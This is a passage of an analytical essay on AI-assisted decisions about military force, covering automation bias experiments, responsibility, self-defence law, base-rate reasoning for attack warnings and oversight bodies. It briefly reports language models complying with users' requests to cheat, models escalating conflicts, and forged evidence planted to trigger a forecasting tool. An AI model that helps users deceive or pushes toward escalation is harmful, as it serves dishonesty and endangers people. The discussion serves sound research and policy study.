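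Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds, and conclude that aversion was more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. The number of rounds they analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it. The researchers point out that people may also keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

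Senior officers also appear cautious about AI. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train people who may become generals and admirals. The survey, reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026), used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a description at random to estimate how much each one matters. Each officer rated their trust in nine hypothetical military uses of AI, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

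Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust, lowering it by 0.31 at their highest level. The highest level of precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with no regulation. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with a system that shared control with a human. One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". Whether an adversary had adopted the same technology made no clear difference to trust.

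These results count against the idea that officers trust machines in all circumstances. They are weaker evidence about whether officers defer to AI advice, because the officers received no advice to accept or reject. Lushenko presents the study as one of strategic decision-making, but the scenario was a large war already under way. Brookings' *Trust but verify* appears to cover the same experiment, which it describes as a test of willingness to work with AI "on the battlefield".

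Advice can also influence moral choices, even when people say they distrust its source. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work with an adviser for three months, 41 with a humanoid robot and 21 with a human. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they could save all the soldiers but lose four million civilians, save all the civilians but lose six million soldiers, or choose one of three compromises.

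When the adviser recommended the fewest deaths overall, 49 per cent of cadets advised by the robot and 48 per cent of those advised by the human changed their answers. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers changed them again. Explanations that amounted to simple obedience never exceeded 8 per cent of responses. Several cadets doubted that a machine could judge morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

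The robot seems to have had about as much influence as the human, although a study with only 21 people in one group could easily miss a moderate difference. No group answered the question again without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds because they had more time to think. The experiment did not measure whether cadets who followed the robot felt less responsible for their choice.

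### Feeling responsible

The most direct evidence comes from *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (Salatino, Prevel and colleagues, 2025), a study of military cadets. According to its preprint, the cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. They reported feeling less responsible when they worked with AI, as Cummings's idea would predict.

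Salatino and colleagues got a different result from an indirect measure of "sense of agency", the feeling of having caused an event. Psychologists can estimate this feeling by asking people to judge the time between an action and its result, because people who feel in control tend to perceive a shorter gap. The indirect measure of agency rose in morally difficult situations. People may therefore say that they are less responsible while still feeling that they caused what happened.

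Military life can affect people's sense of agency even without AI. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (2020), a study of junior cadets and civilians, found signs that the cadets had a weaker sense of agency even when they chose freely. A study of soldiers therefore needs to compare those who use AI with similar soldiers who do not. Otherwise, researchers may mistake an effect of military life for an effect of AI.

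The evidence is stronger that people behave worse when they can leave the details to a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. In an experiment with 597 people, about 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. That share fell to about 75 per cent when people wrote explicit rules for a machine, about 50 per cent when they chose examples to train it, and about 15 per cent when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave similar results.

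The researchers' explanation is that a vague instruction lets people profit from cheating without asking for it, which makes it easier to keep thinking of themselves as honest. The 15 per cent figure needs some caution because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so random settings would have put about one person in seven in that category. The main results still held when the researchers analysed the reported die rolls instead of these categories.

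In a further experiment by Köbis and colleagues, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. The study found no evidence that the participants asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. The opportunity to be vague may therefore matter more than the presence of a machine. However, about half of the human agents refused a request to cheat fully, while older language models, including GPT-4, overwhelmingly complied.

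These experiments are closer to automated self-defence than to decision support, because a head of government who receives a forecast still has to order the strike explicitly. But a minister might be vague earlier, by asking for a warning system that never misses an attack without saying how many false alarms are acceptable, and later blame a false alarm on the machine.

People may also choose AI because it offers an excuse. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants who involved an AI system in dividing money gave less to the recipient, and those who held the AI more responsible were more likely to use it. Because participants chose whether to involve the system, the result does not show that using it made them selfish. Some may have already decided to keep more money and used the AI as an excuse.

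By contrast, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that people acted more for the common good when they delegated to machines. It also describes an older experiment in which people who could delegate to other humans tended to pick those who would give away the least. Leaders have always been able to leave unpleasant work to subordinates, so to show that AI adds to the problem, researchers need to compare it with human staff as well as with no help at all.

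### Blame from other people

Earlier research on how people judge machines had reached no consistent conclusion, according to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023). In *The Moral Deficiency Effect of Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making* (2025), Hu, Li and colleagues found that people had weaker moral reactions to unethical decisions by AI than to those by humans. They attribute this to people seeing AI as less able to act and to feel. In earlier studies summarised by Tossell and colleagues, observers blamed humans more than robots for harmful actions but blamed robots more for harmful failures to act. The difference shrank when the robot seemed more human.

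The machine makes the decision in those comparisons. Because a human makes it in the invented case, the public would have less reason to react mildly unless it came to attribute the strike to the machine.

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) tested how people respond when someone chooses to delegate a decision to a language model. Participants were about as generous and cooperative with the model when another person had delegated to it as when it had taken over at random, scoring 0.53 and 0.55 on an index of such behaviour. They also thought it was generally appropriate to delegate openly. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that people punish delegation in ordinary social exchanges, but a public grieving after a mistaken war may be less tolerant.

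Lushenko expects political and military leaders who accepted AI advice to face consequences, from censure to removal, if the resulting war failed, and suggests that congressional approval might shield commanders from blame when AI causes accidents. Both are conjectures, because the survey measured trust rather than blame. None of these studies had members of the public judge a head of government who started a war on mistaken advice. A useful experiment would keep the war and its death toll the same and vary whether the leader had relied on AI, a human analyst or no adviser. It would also need to measure blame for the false belief separately from blame for acting on it, because voters might forgive only the false belief.

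### From cadets to cabinets

Horowitz and Kahn say that fairly junior personnel would carry out their aircraft task, "rather than elites working in the White House". This supports their choice to test the general public but limits what their results show about presidents. A head of government usually has longer than ten seconds to decide and can ask for a second opinion. But nobody can check a forecast of war against a picture guide, and a leader who strikes first may never learn whether the predicted attack was coming. Leaders have careers and reputations at stake, which may encourage care but also gives them more reason to want an excuse.

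In the advice experiments, each participant dealt directly with a clearly labelled adviser, so the results cannot show what happens when an analyst defers to a forecast and a leader then defers to the analyst.

There is just as little direct evidence about groups. In a cabinet, one minister may notice an error that the others missed, or each may assume that somebody else has checked. Kahn and colleagues propose studies of more senior officers and laboratory experiments with teams. They also warn that an organisation could instruct its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. Those staff would make the same errors as people with automation bias, but whoever wrote the procedures would be at fault.

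A better tool will not necessarily reduce the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Forecasts of war may be especially likely to create misplaced trust because attacks are rare. A system that correctly predicts peace for several years can earn its users' confidence before anyone knows whether it can recognise a real attack.

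### Changing the interface

If design helps to create a moral buffer, better design might reduce it, for example by no longer presenting AI as human. Erskine and Miller argue that leaders who think a system reasons and seeks the truth will be more willing to defer to it. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* (2025) similarly argues that chatbot users may shift responsibility with excuses such as "ChatGPT told me to do that". In a policy brief for Erskine's project, the engineers Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams add that human-like language makes people forget how much humans shape these systems. They recommend documenting the separate roles of people and software.

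These arguments are reasonable, but they do not show that a plainer display would work. Tossell and colleagues compared a humanoid robot with a human, not with text on a screen, so their study did not test whether removing the robot's face would reduce its influence. A bare number might even seem more objective than advice from a talking machine.

There is more direct evidence about warnings of a system's limits. In the aircraft experiments, some participants read that their adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", while others read that it was still being tested and trained. Among all 9,000 adults, the better description made people about two percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice. In the later comparison, the description made almost no difference to the 702 young people, but the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser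 was described as well tested. A warning may therefore help mainly those who know how to use it. The experiment does not show that the warning made their answers more accurate, because the quality of the advice did not depend on the description, and a participant who ignored the less tested adviser could avoid a bad recommendation or miss a good one.

Kahn and colleagues point to research suggesting that the most effective designs make users think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Intelligence analysts could, for example, record their own assessment before they see the forecast. Participants in the aircraft experiments also answered first, but the researchers needed that order to measure changes and did not compare it with the reverse.

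Another proposal is to remind users that the decision is theirs. Erskine uses the Super aEgis II, an armed robotic sentry tested in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, as an example of a tool rather than a moral agent. Its spoken warning to people who approach is that "we'll shoot". The "we" could mean the soldiers who control the gun, or the soldiers and the gun together, and the second reading makes the machine sound like a partner in the decision. This warning is for the person approaching, but designers face the same choice of wording when they write messages for operators. A screen could display "you are about to authorise fire", and a leader's briefing could state that the forecast is not a decision to use force.

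None of the experiments described here compared such wordings. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Nils Köbis says that interfaces should make it harder for people to shift responsibility to the machine, but leaves how to design them to future research. Köbis and colleagues did test explicit prohibitions on cheating. These reduced the language models' compliance with dishonest requests, usually without eliminating it, but the tests did not measure whether users felt more responsible.

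A trial of reminders would have to measure what people do as well as how responsible they feel. A head of government who reads "this decision is yours" may feel responsible and still approve the strike without asking where the forecast came from.

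## What an AI forecast can show about the lawfulness of force

A head of government who asks where a forecast came from must still decide what it proves. Force is lawful or justified only if several conditions are all met, and each requires both a prediction and a judgement about how much doubt, risk or harm is acceptable. The international lawyer Marco Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, argues that software could help with some of the predictions, but that necessity and proportionality would be very difficult to translate into code. The table separates the prediction from the judgement for each condition.

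| Condition | What a model might detect or forecast | What people must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Armed attack | Whether an attack has begun, how large it is and who launched it | Whether it is serious enough to count as an armed attack |
| Imminence | Whether and when another state will attack | How close and how certain the attack must be |
| Necessity | Whether talks, sanctions or better defences would stop the attack | How long a state must try them, and at what risk to itself |
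| Proportionality | The deaths and damage that each response would cause | Whether that harm is excessive for the purpose of defence |
| Reasonable chance of success | The likely course of the fighting | What counts as success |

### Whether an attack has begun or is close

Software can most easily recognise an attack that has already started. Deeks and colleagues think machine learning is especially suited to detecting cyber attacks, because these leave measurable patterns in network traffic. Identifying the attacker is harder. South Korea took several weeks to attribute the sinking of one of its warships to North Korea, and writers of malicious code can plant clues that implicate somebody else.

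The attack must also be serious enough. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for force of a certain scale and effect. The United States rejects that threshold and treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack. Two governments could therefore accept the same estimate of the damage from a cyber attack but disagree about whether the victim may respond with force.

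A state that claims self-defence before an attack has begun has to predict the attack. Roscini thinks that if the law allows anticipatory self-defence at all, the attack must be unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else. A model might estimate the timing from troop movements and weapons stockpiles, but more data cannot settle how close the attack must be, because states disagree about the rule.

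The estimate is also open to doubt. According to Deeks and colleagues, there have been fairly few recognised armed attacks since 1945, and their circumstances vary so much that one may be a poor guide to another. Governments also bluff. Iraq massed troops near Kuwait in 1990 and then invaded, but it massed them there again in 1994 without invading.

The worry about scarce data dates from 2018, when a predictive model usually had to learn from many past examples of the event it predicted. Current language models can interpret intelligence reports without training on a special dataset built from past wars, so the shortage now matters most for testing. There have been too few invasions to measure precisely how well a system predicts them.

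A model may also reflect a state's own interpretation of the law. Deeks and colleagues expect a government that reads the Charter permissively to train its software on different historical examples than a cautious government would. If that software later classifies an attack as imminent, it is applying that government's policy, so its output is not independent evidence that the policy is lawful.

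Roscini reports that Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard have suggested widening the idea of imminence if AI proves better than people at predicting the future. On that reasoning, a state might act against a foreign ruler whose character and past behaviour led a model to predict an attack sooner or later. Roscini replies that this mistakes probability for certainty. International politics is not limited to two players and a fixed set of moves, as chess is for a computer program.

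### What a warning means in numbers

Suppose that the tool in the invented case detects 90 per cent of real preparations for an attack and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of other weeks. When the tool gives a warning, the head of government needs to know how likely an attack is. That depends partly on how common attacks are in weeks like this one, which statisticians call the base rate. The leader could misread the 90 per cent figure as the reliability of a warning, when it is how often the tool gives a warning if an attack is coming.

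If *b* is the base rate, the chance of an attack after a warning is 0.9*b* ÷ (0.9*b* + 0.05(1 − *b*)). The numerator is the share of weeks with a correct warning, and the denominator is the share with any warning.

| | If 1 week in 100 ends in attack | If 1 week in 5 ends in attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks that end in attack | 10 | 200 |
| Correct warnings | 9 | 180 |
| False alarms | About 50 | 40 |
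| Chance of attack after a warning | About 15 per cent | About 82 per cent |
| Chance of attack after no warning | About 0.1 per cent | About 2.6 per cent |

The same warning from the same tool can mean that an attack is fairly unlikely or very likely. In the first column, the warning is still useful because it raises the estimated chance of an attack from 1 per cent to 15 per cent. But a leader who struck after every such warning would be wrong about 85 times in 100. Even in the second column, nearly one strike in five would hit a neighbour that was not about to attack.

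The final percentage in a forecast looks like a measurement, although it depends heavily on a base rate that someone has to choose because the right one can't be looked up. They have to decide whether this week resembles every week of the past twenty years or only the weeks that followed an ultimatum. A chief of defence who already expects war will tend to choose the second comparison, and the warning will then seem to confirm what they believed.

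The false-alarm rate may also be higher in a crisis than in the many quiet weeks when developers can measure it. In a crisis, the neighbour may call up reserves and move missiles because it fears being attacked. If such precautions raised the rate to 30 per cent, an 82 per cent chance of attack would fall to about 43 per cent.

A second warning helps only if it is independent. If another tool with the same record but entirely separate sources and methods also gave a warning in the first column, the chance of attack would rise from 15 per cent to about 77 per cent. If the second tool used the same intelligence as the first, its warning might add almost nothing. The careful leader in the earlier version of the case had this problem, because the analysts who seemed to confirm the forecast had relied on the same corrupted data.

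Before relying on a warning, a leader therefore needs answers to at least these questions:

- Is the percentage the share of past attacks that the tool detected, or the chance of an attack now?
- How often do comparable weeks end in an attack, and who chose the comparison?
- How many false alarms did the tool give in earlier crises, as opposed to quiet periods?
- How many real attacks did the developers test it on?
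- What evidence produced this warning, and do the other sources rely on the same evidence?
- Could the neighbour, or a third state, have planted it?

The number of real attacks in the test can matter far less than the base rate or the false alarm rate. If a tool detected nine out of ten past attacks, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 per cent to nearly 100. But at 55 per cent, the chance of attack in the first column would fall only from 15 per cent to 10. A leader with little time should therefore ask about the base rate and false alarms first.

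The evidence behind a forecast also matters legally. Roscini argues, following Deeks and colleagues, that a system reporting a 90 per cent likelihood that a neighbour will attack would also need to give its grounds, such as satellite images of troop movements, stockpiles of weapons and the neighbour's past behaviour in similar situations. Leaders could then add what they know from other sources, notice what is missing, and present the evidence to the Security Council, which is unlikely to accept a percentage as a reason for war. Some models' forecasts cannot be fully explained, because even the developers may not know how much weight each piece of information received.

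The last question matters because the arithmetic holds only if nobody is trying to trigger the alarm. Deeks and colleagues describe how an attacker could provoke a victim into attacking a third state by routing a cyber attack through that state's systems and adding forged recordings and fake social-media traffic. An enemy who knew how the model worked could choose the evidence most likely to produce a warning, and the false-alarm rate from earlier tests would then be of little use.

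### Alternatives to force and the scale of a response

Even an 82 per cent chance of attack would not make a strike necessary if the state had a reasonable alternative. Roscini explains that a state need not have tried every alternative if it could reasonably expect the untried ones to fail. A leader who strikes without contacting the neighbour is therefore relying on a second forecast, that contact would fail.

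AI might improve that forecast. Roscini suggests that models could analyse past conflicts, diplomatic messages and military capabilities to estimate whether measures short of force would be enough. They might also predict whether a state that has stopped attacking will start again, much as American court software estimates the risk of reoffending. But courts have records of very large numbers of defendants, while Roscini doubts that enough relevant and accurate data exist about states acting in self-defence.

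Better long-range prediction would weaken the case for an early strike. Roscini points out that the longer the time before an expected attack, the stronger the pressure on the threatened state to settle the matter peacefully. A forecast of an attack next year gives a government a year to negotiate, strengthen its defences and bring the dispute to the Security Council. This is a problem for Grimal and Pollard's argument even if a model's prediction is certain.

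Proportionality also requires forecasts, and AI may be better suited to some of them. Software can estimate the blast from a weapon, the number of civilians nearby and the damage to buildings or the environment. It might also show that hitting one command centre would stop an attack more effectively than hitting several missile sites. But a state that acts before an attack has no actual attack to compare its response with. It must estimate how large the attack would have been, and have a basis for that estimate, before it can judge whether its response is excessive.

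Lawyers also disagree about what to compare the response with. Some think it should roughly match the attack. The International Court of Justice seemed to take this approach in 2003 to an American operation against Iran that had destroyed two frigates and several other vessels and aircraft. It found the operation disproportionate to the mining of a single American warship, which was severely damaged but did not sink, and on which nobody died. Most scholars, including Roscini, instead compare the response with what is needed to end the attack.

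Roscini acknowledges that software can compare two amounts of damage more easily than it can weigh damage against a purpose. A government might therefore come to treat the comparison of damage as the legal test simply because its tool can calculate it. That would be a poor reason to choose a legal rule, and it could lead the government to reject a defence that it needs.

Roscini's account of why machines cannot make the judgement itself is partly out of date. It relies on a 2019 Red Cross paper for the claim that AI cannot grasp concepts or reason abstractly, but current language models can write a competent legal argument that a response is excessive, or that it is not. It is still difficult to determine which argument should prevail and who has the authority to decide.

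Each additional forecast adds uncertainty. Suppose there is an 82 per cent chance of an attack, an 80 per cent chance that talks would fail and an 80 per cent chance that a strike would prevent the attack. If the three are independent, the chance that all are true is about 52 per cent. Deeks and colleagues describe a related danger, in which a small bias in one model's output feeds into a second model and then a third. A leader who receives only the final result may not know how many estimates it depends on.

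### Whether a war can be won

The just war tradition's requirement of a reasonable chance of success seems to be the condition best suited to a predictive model. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, takes this use of AI seriously. People predict wars badly. They often overestimate how quickly they will win, and sometimes underestimate resistance, as when Russian and Western experts widely expected Ukraine's to collapse in 2022. Leaders have also gone to war out of fear, frustration or a desire for revenge. A system without these motives might help them recognise a war they cannot win.

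Renic nevertheless thinks the hope is misplaced, mainly because success has no common scale. For Ukraine, it might mean recovering Crimea, recovering all the territory lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent state. The meaning may also change during a single war. A model that learns from past victories would therefore have to treat very different outcomes as examples of the same thing.

His second objection is that some causes of victory, such as morale, willpower and luck, are much harder to measure than the size, equipment, finances and geography that one public index uses to rank 145 armed forces. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics that were often irrelevant or inaccurate, including counts of enemy dead, and underestimated how long their opponents would keep fighting.

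In 2011, a model would probably have predicted correctly that NATO would defeat Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. The country then fell apart politically, and slave markets later appeared there. Renic argues that an accurate forecast of the fighting would have distracted leaders from asking what a just peace would require.

The forecasts may still be useful despite these objections. A leader can ask a model how likely a specific result is, such as the government still controlling its capital a year later, and the answer could be more accurate than a general's. Morale and luck also mislead human experts, so a fair test would compare the model with those experts rather than with perfect foresight. Libya was not only a failure of prediction, since someone could have asked a model about the years after the war. Renic argues more convincingly that leaders must decide which result would justify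 the deaths, and that they cannot settle this from the record of past wars.

Renic raises similar doubts about limited force, such as a single missile strike. Some writers hold that a state should presume against even a small strike if it is likely to grow into a war. A model might estimate that risk, but Renic worries that working with fast software encourages "action bias", the tendency to act when doing nothing would be wiser. Football goalkeepers show this bias when they dive for a penalty, although they might save more by staying still. Renic has no experiment with leaders to show how large the risk is.

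### Predicted permissibility

A leader who overlooks these gaps may take a forecast of attack as proof that force is permissible. Erskine discusses this risk of predicted permissibility in *Before Algorithmic Armageddon* (2024). She writes that AI inserts "unwarranted certainty and singularity" into these judgements. Certainty means treating a probability as a fact, and singularity means treating one possible future as the only one.

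In the invented case, the neighbour's troop movements could have been preparation for an attack, an exercise, a bluff or a precaution against being attacked. The tool selected the first explanation. Once the chain of command had repeated it, the others might never have reached the head of government, who would then have had to choose between striking first and waiting for an attack that seemed certain. The leader could accept full responsibility for that decision and still misunderstand it.

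A forecast can create false certainty in either direction. A mistaken prediction of peace could make a government ignore a real threat, which is a serious danger to its citizens, but it leaves the ban on force in place. A mistaken prediction of war weakens restraint because it removes the doubt about an attack that would normally count against striking.

The problem is also older than AI. Renic cites Erskine's own warning that leaders can use the just war tradition as a checklist and avoid responsibility by submitting to its criteria. Human intelligence services can also present a guess too confidently. AI may worsen the problem because its output is precise, arrives quickly and draws on more data than anyone could read. This account of how leaders will behave is plausible, but the aircraft experiments on automation bias did not test it.

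Erskine would teach leaders that these systems work by statistical inference and that their outputs are "data-driven guesses". Renic would also protect time for legal, political and moral argument, even if that makes the process less efficient. Changing the output might help more with singularity. A tool could show the chances of an attack, an exercise, a bluff and a defensive precaution, and the evidence that would distinguish them.

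### How AI could help leaders hold back

Without an AI forecast, leaders often rely on the judgement of a few tired people with too little time. Under US Army planning guidance, a commander who is extremely short of time may tell the staff to develop only one course of action. In Erskine's project report, the philosopher Karina Vold argues that AI designed to support people, rather than act alone, could strengthen their memory, attention, planning and quantitative reasoning. A staff with such help might have time to examine several options, including some that avoid force. Vold also warns that users may lose skills and become easier to manipulate, and she wants states to monitor these systems continually.

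In the same report, the political scientists Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argue that AI could reduce misunderstandings between adversaries by searching past and current data for patterns that human analysts miss. They focus on "security dilemma sensibility", which means being open to the possibility that an adversary is acting out of fear, and recognising that one's own actions may have caused that fear. They explore the idea through thought experiments on the Cuban Missile Crisis and on Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have thought was cover for a real attack.

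In the invented case, a model might have flagged that the neighbour moved its troops two days after the government's own forces held an exercise near the border. That would not prove the neighbour was afraid, but it would give the leader a reason to call. Holmes and Wheeler do not expect software to replace the call, because trust often depends on personal contact. Their thought experiments show how AI could help but do not settle whether leaders in a crisis would listen.

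A machine's lack of emotion is less clearly an advantage. Roscini recalls a Soviet submarine officer who refused to authorise a nuclear torpedo in 1962, while American depth charges were exploding nearby, because he was not convinced that war had begun. An AI adviser might have read the explosions as an attack. But the story is famous partly because the officer was right and his commander had been ready to fire. The story shows the value of demanding better evidence, and designers could require a machine to do the same.

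Deeks and colleagues emphasise that AI could help leaders make better-informed decisions about force. They doubt that leaders calculate the effects of false positives and false negatives before using force in as much detail as health officials routinely do. A model could help a government estimate the damage it would suffer if it waited, the damage it would cause by striking unnecessarily, and the damage the other side would inflict in return.

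Leaders who made such calculations would have to consider false alarms, but the results would not always support restraint. Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people and a strike that prevented it would kill 10,000. At a 15 per cent chance of attack, waiting would lead to 15,000 deaths on average, which is more than the strike would cause. Yet in 85 cases out of 100, the state would have killed 10,000 people to stop an attack that was never coming. The norms of restraint exist partly to prevent leaders from acting on such calculations.

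Leaders could also use simulations. In a conventional war game, people play the adversary. Deeks and colleagues and Roscini think AI could make these exercises more realistic, and Roscini adds that they could reveal other ways out of a crisis. The results would still depend on how the simulated adversary behaves. If a simulated neighbour attacks in 900 runs out of 1,000, the real neighbour does not necessarily have a 90 per cent chance of attacking, because the figure describes only the model. Comparing the software's choices with those of experienced officials could show whether it escalates more readily than they do, but both could be wrong even if they closely agreed.

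A government can also limit what it does with a warning. Benjamin Zala, another contributor to Erskine's project, recommends restricting the uses of AI-assisted warnings about nuclear attack, and giving research priority to tasks such as planning evasive manoeuvres and checking compliance with arms control. The same approach would suit the invented case, where a 15 per cent chance of attack is far too low to support a claim that the attack is unavoidable, but high enough to justify dispersing aircraft, moving civilians away from the border and telephoning the neighbour. If the warning proved false, those steps would do much less harm than a war.

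### Whether a leader could be at fault for ignoring a good tool

There is a legal as well as a moral case against ignoring a reliable tool. Roscini notes that a state must judge necessity and proportionality using all the information reasonably available at the time. Because AI can make more information available, it could raise the standard that states have to meet. A government that already had relevant evidence would then find it harder to defend disregarding it, though not every government would be obliged to buy the newest system.

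The clearest case is a leader who strikes although a reliable tool has given no warning. With the figures used above, the absence of a warning lowers the chance of an attack from 20 per cent to less than 3 per cent in a severe crisis, and from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent in an ordinary week. The leader might still have good reason to act, for instance if an intercepted order showed that an attack was about to begin. The tool misses one attack in ten, and a human source may have information that the tool lacks. But a leader who struck because of a personal suspicion would have little defence.

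A leader who receives a warning from the tool and decides not to strike would not break the ban on force, because the Charter permits self-defence without requiring it. The leader could still fail their own citizens by doing nothing at all. The duty to protect them supports taking precautions and investigating the warning long before it supports an attack.

Fault also depends on whether the leader had good reason to trust the tool. The leader would need to know that it had performed well in comparable crises, that its evidence was available in time and that nobody had found signs of tampering. A leader who distrusts an untested product and explains why has exercised judgement. It is harder to defend a leader who consults the tool every morning but relies on it only when it supports a strike.

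## Dividing duties among ministers, commanders, advisers and technical staff

Suppose an inquiry into the strike in the invented case questions everyone involved. The engineers who trained the model delivered what the contract required. The official who installed it assumed that the engineers had tested it on past crises. The analyst added a caution to the forecast, but a colleague cut it to save space. The chief of defence trusted the intelligence service, the minister trusted the chief of defence, and the head of government trusted them both. Each contributed to the war and can name somebody else who should have caught the mistake. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands.

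Leaders are responsible for the strike, but that principle alone does not settle whether an analyst should report the tool's past false alarms or whether a minister should ask about them. Existing job descriptions may not settle it either. In Erskine's project report, Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis warn that AI systems will reroute information inside a government and bypass or cut some lines of accountability. They want governments to plan for this and redraw those lines.

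### Five duties

Erskine's condition that an agent has a duty only if it can carry it out suggests how to divide the work. People's duties should match what they are able to know and change. At least five duties are involved:

- to decide whether the conditions for using force are met, and to order or refuse it;
- to advise, which means reporting what the evidence supports and where it is weak;
- to question advice before acting on it or passing it on;
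- to disclose the tool's known faults and limits without waiting for somebody to ask;
- to maintain the tool, by testing it, protecting it from tampering and switching it off if it fails.

One person may have several of these duties. A chief of defence, for example, questions the analysts and advises the minister, but does not decide on war. Someone can fail in a duty while others carry out theirs. A leader may question everyone carefully and still be misled because a supplier hid a fault. A minister who never asked about doubts has neglected a duty, even if an analyst forgot to mention one.

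Dividing the work creates a risk that nobody checks the whole. The engineers may confirm that the software runs correctly, and the lawyers may confirm that an imminent attack would justify force, while nobody asks whether this software can recognise an imminent attack. Someone has to check that the separate answers fit together, and the minister of defence is well placed to do so because, in the model chain, the minister takes the proposal to the head of government.

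### An oversight body for AI

The most ambitious proposal is proxy responsibility, under which somebody answers for an AI system's output much as a dog's owner answers for a bite. Sienknecht proposes it in *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, arguing that when an opaque system and many people shape a decision, nobody can attribute the system's part in it to any one individual. Sienknecht's earlier conference paper, *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* (2024), gives the moral reason for it, which is that it is unacceptable for a state to use lethal violence when there is nobody to blame for any wrongdoing.

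Someone must be in a position to accept that responsibility, so Sienknecht proposes an AI oversight body. According to the policy brief in Erskine's project report, its members would include experts in law, ethics and technology, people from civil society, developers, decision-makers and integrators, who fit an AI tool into an organisation. The body would be part of the military, alongside its other departments, and would have strong links to politics, the law and business. It would advise the people involved in a decision on the use of force but could not veto the decision.

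Sienknecht holds that such a body creates the conditions for attributing proxy responsibility to individuals. The members might answer for the tool's output, because they examined the tool and vouched for it. Or the officials they advise, the minister and the head of government, might answer for it, because after a clear briefing they could no longer plead ignorance of the tool's limits. The case for holding the officials answerable is stronger, because they would know what could go wrong, while the members would be taking responsibility for something they had no power to stop.

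The proposed membership is also a problem, because developers and decision-makers would be reviewing tools they had built or wanted to use. *A red line and oversight framework for government AI* proposes a review body at Google, with some rules that a government could copy. Google's cloud business would hold only two of the seven seats, and staff would step aside when the body reviewed their own deals. Anyone who wanted to dissolve the body would have to give notice and disclose every uncorrected breach it had found.

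Sienknecht describes the oversight body as a mechanism for democratic oversight. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that a bureaucracy using AI can have democratic legitimacy if all the people in it who are moral agents answer to elected officials. A company's engineer answers to the company, so to provide democratic oversight by this standard, the body would need members whom a minister or the legislature could appoint and remove.

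Assaad and Williams suggest a more independent arrangement in Erskine's project report. Trained experts would formally assess the risks of each system and list the events that should trigger a new assessment. An independent regulator, perhaps modelled on those for nuclear safety, would make sure the experts did this properly and the military acted on the results. A regulator outside the armed forces would find it easier to refuse approval than an advisory body inside them, but harder to get secret intelligence. A government could have both, with the regulator approving tools in peacetime and the advisory body helping leaders interpret their output in a crisis.

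### Integrators

Neither body can vouch for a tool unless somebody knows how it works in the government using it. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) gives this task to integrators, who work between the developers who build a system and the leaders, officers and advisers who use it. Integrators may be project managers, lawyers, systems engineers or specialists in security or interface design. They have to understand both sides, because developers often know little about international politics and senior officials seldom know much about software. Nobody notices them when they do the job well, which is one reason official guidance has tended to overlook them.

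An incident in 2025 shows what can happen without well-trained integrators. Senior American officials discussed forthcoming strikes on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app, and accidentally added a journalist because one official's phone had stored a wrong number after an automatic contact suggestion. Nobody had broken the app's encryption. Müller and colleagues think that such integrators would have spotted the danger of planning military operations on a phone that updates its contacts automatically.

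Müller and colleagues set out ten areas of work for integrators, and apply them to a government that wants to use an off-the-shelf language model in decisions about force. In order of time, the main duties are:

- before the purchase, to ask whether the government should use the model for this purpose at all, who made it, and what data they trained it on;
- during installation, to test and adjust the model, write any missing documentation, and teach users when it is likely to fail;
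- while it is in use, to log what goes in and comes out, compare its advice with independent checks, and watch for updates that change its behaviour;
- in an emergency, to be able to shut down every use of it from one place.

They also suggest that several people should independently verify the grounds for any attack based on the model's advice. Some of their other suggestions go beyond a technical job. They would have integrators make sure the weapons in a first attack can be called off at the last minute, and advise the government to prepare a policy on compensation for a mistaken attack. Commanders and ministers should do that work, though an integrator could remind them of it.

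Some of the technical evidence in *Integrators at war* is dated. Its warning that language models escalate conflicts more than people do rests on a 2024 study of models much weaker than those of late 2026. An integrator would have to test a current model to find out whether it behaves the same way.

Once a state has struck first, Müller and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to show that a forecast of attack was wrong, although captured documents or defectors sometimes reveal what the other government intended. Integrators can test a tool more reliably on past crises that ended peacefully, where a prediction of attack would have been a clear mistake.

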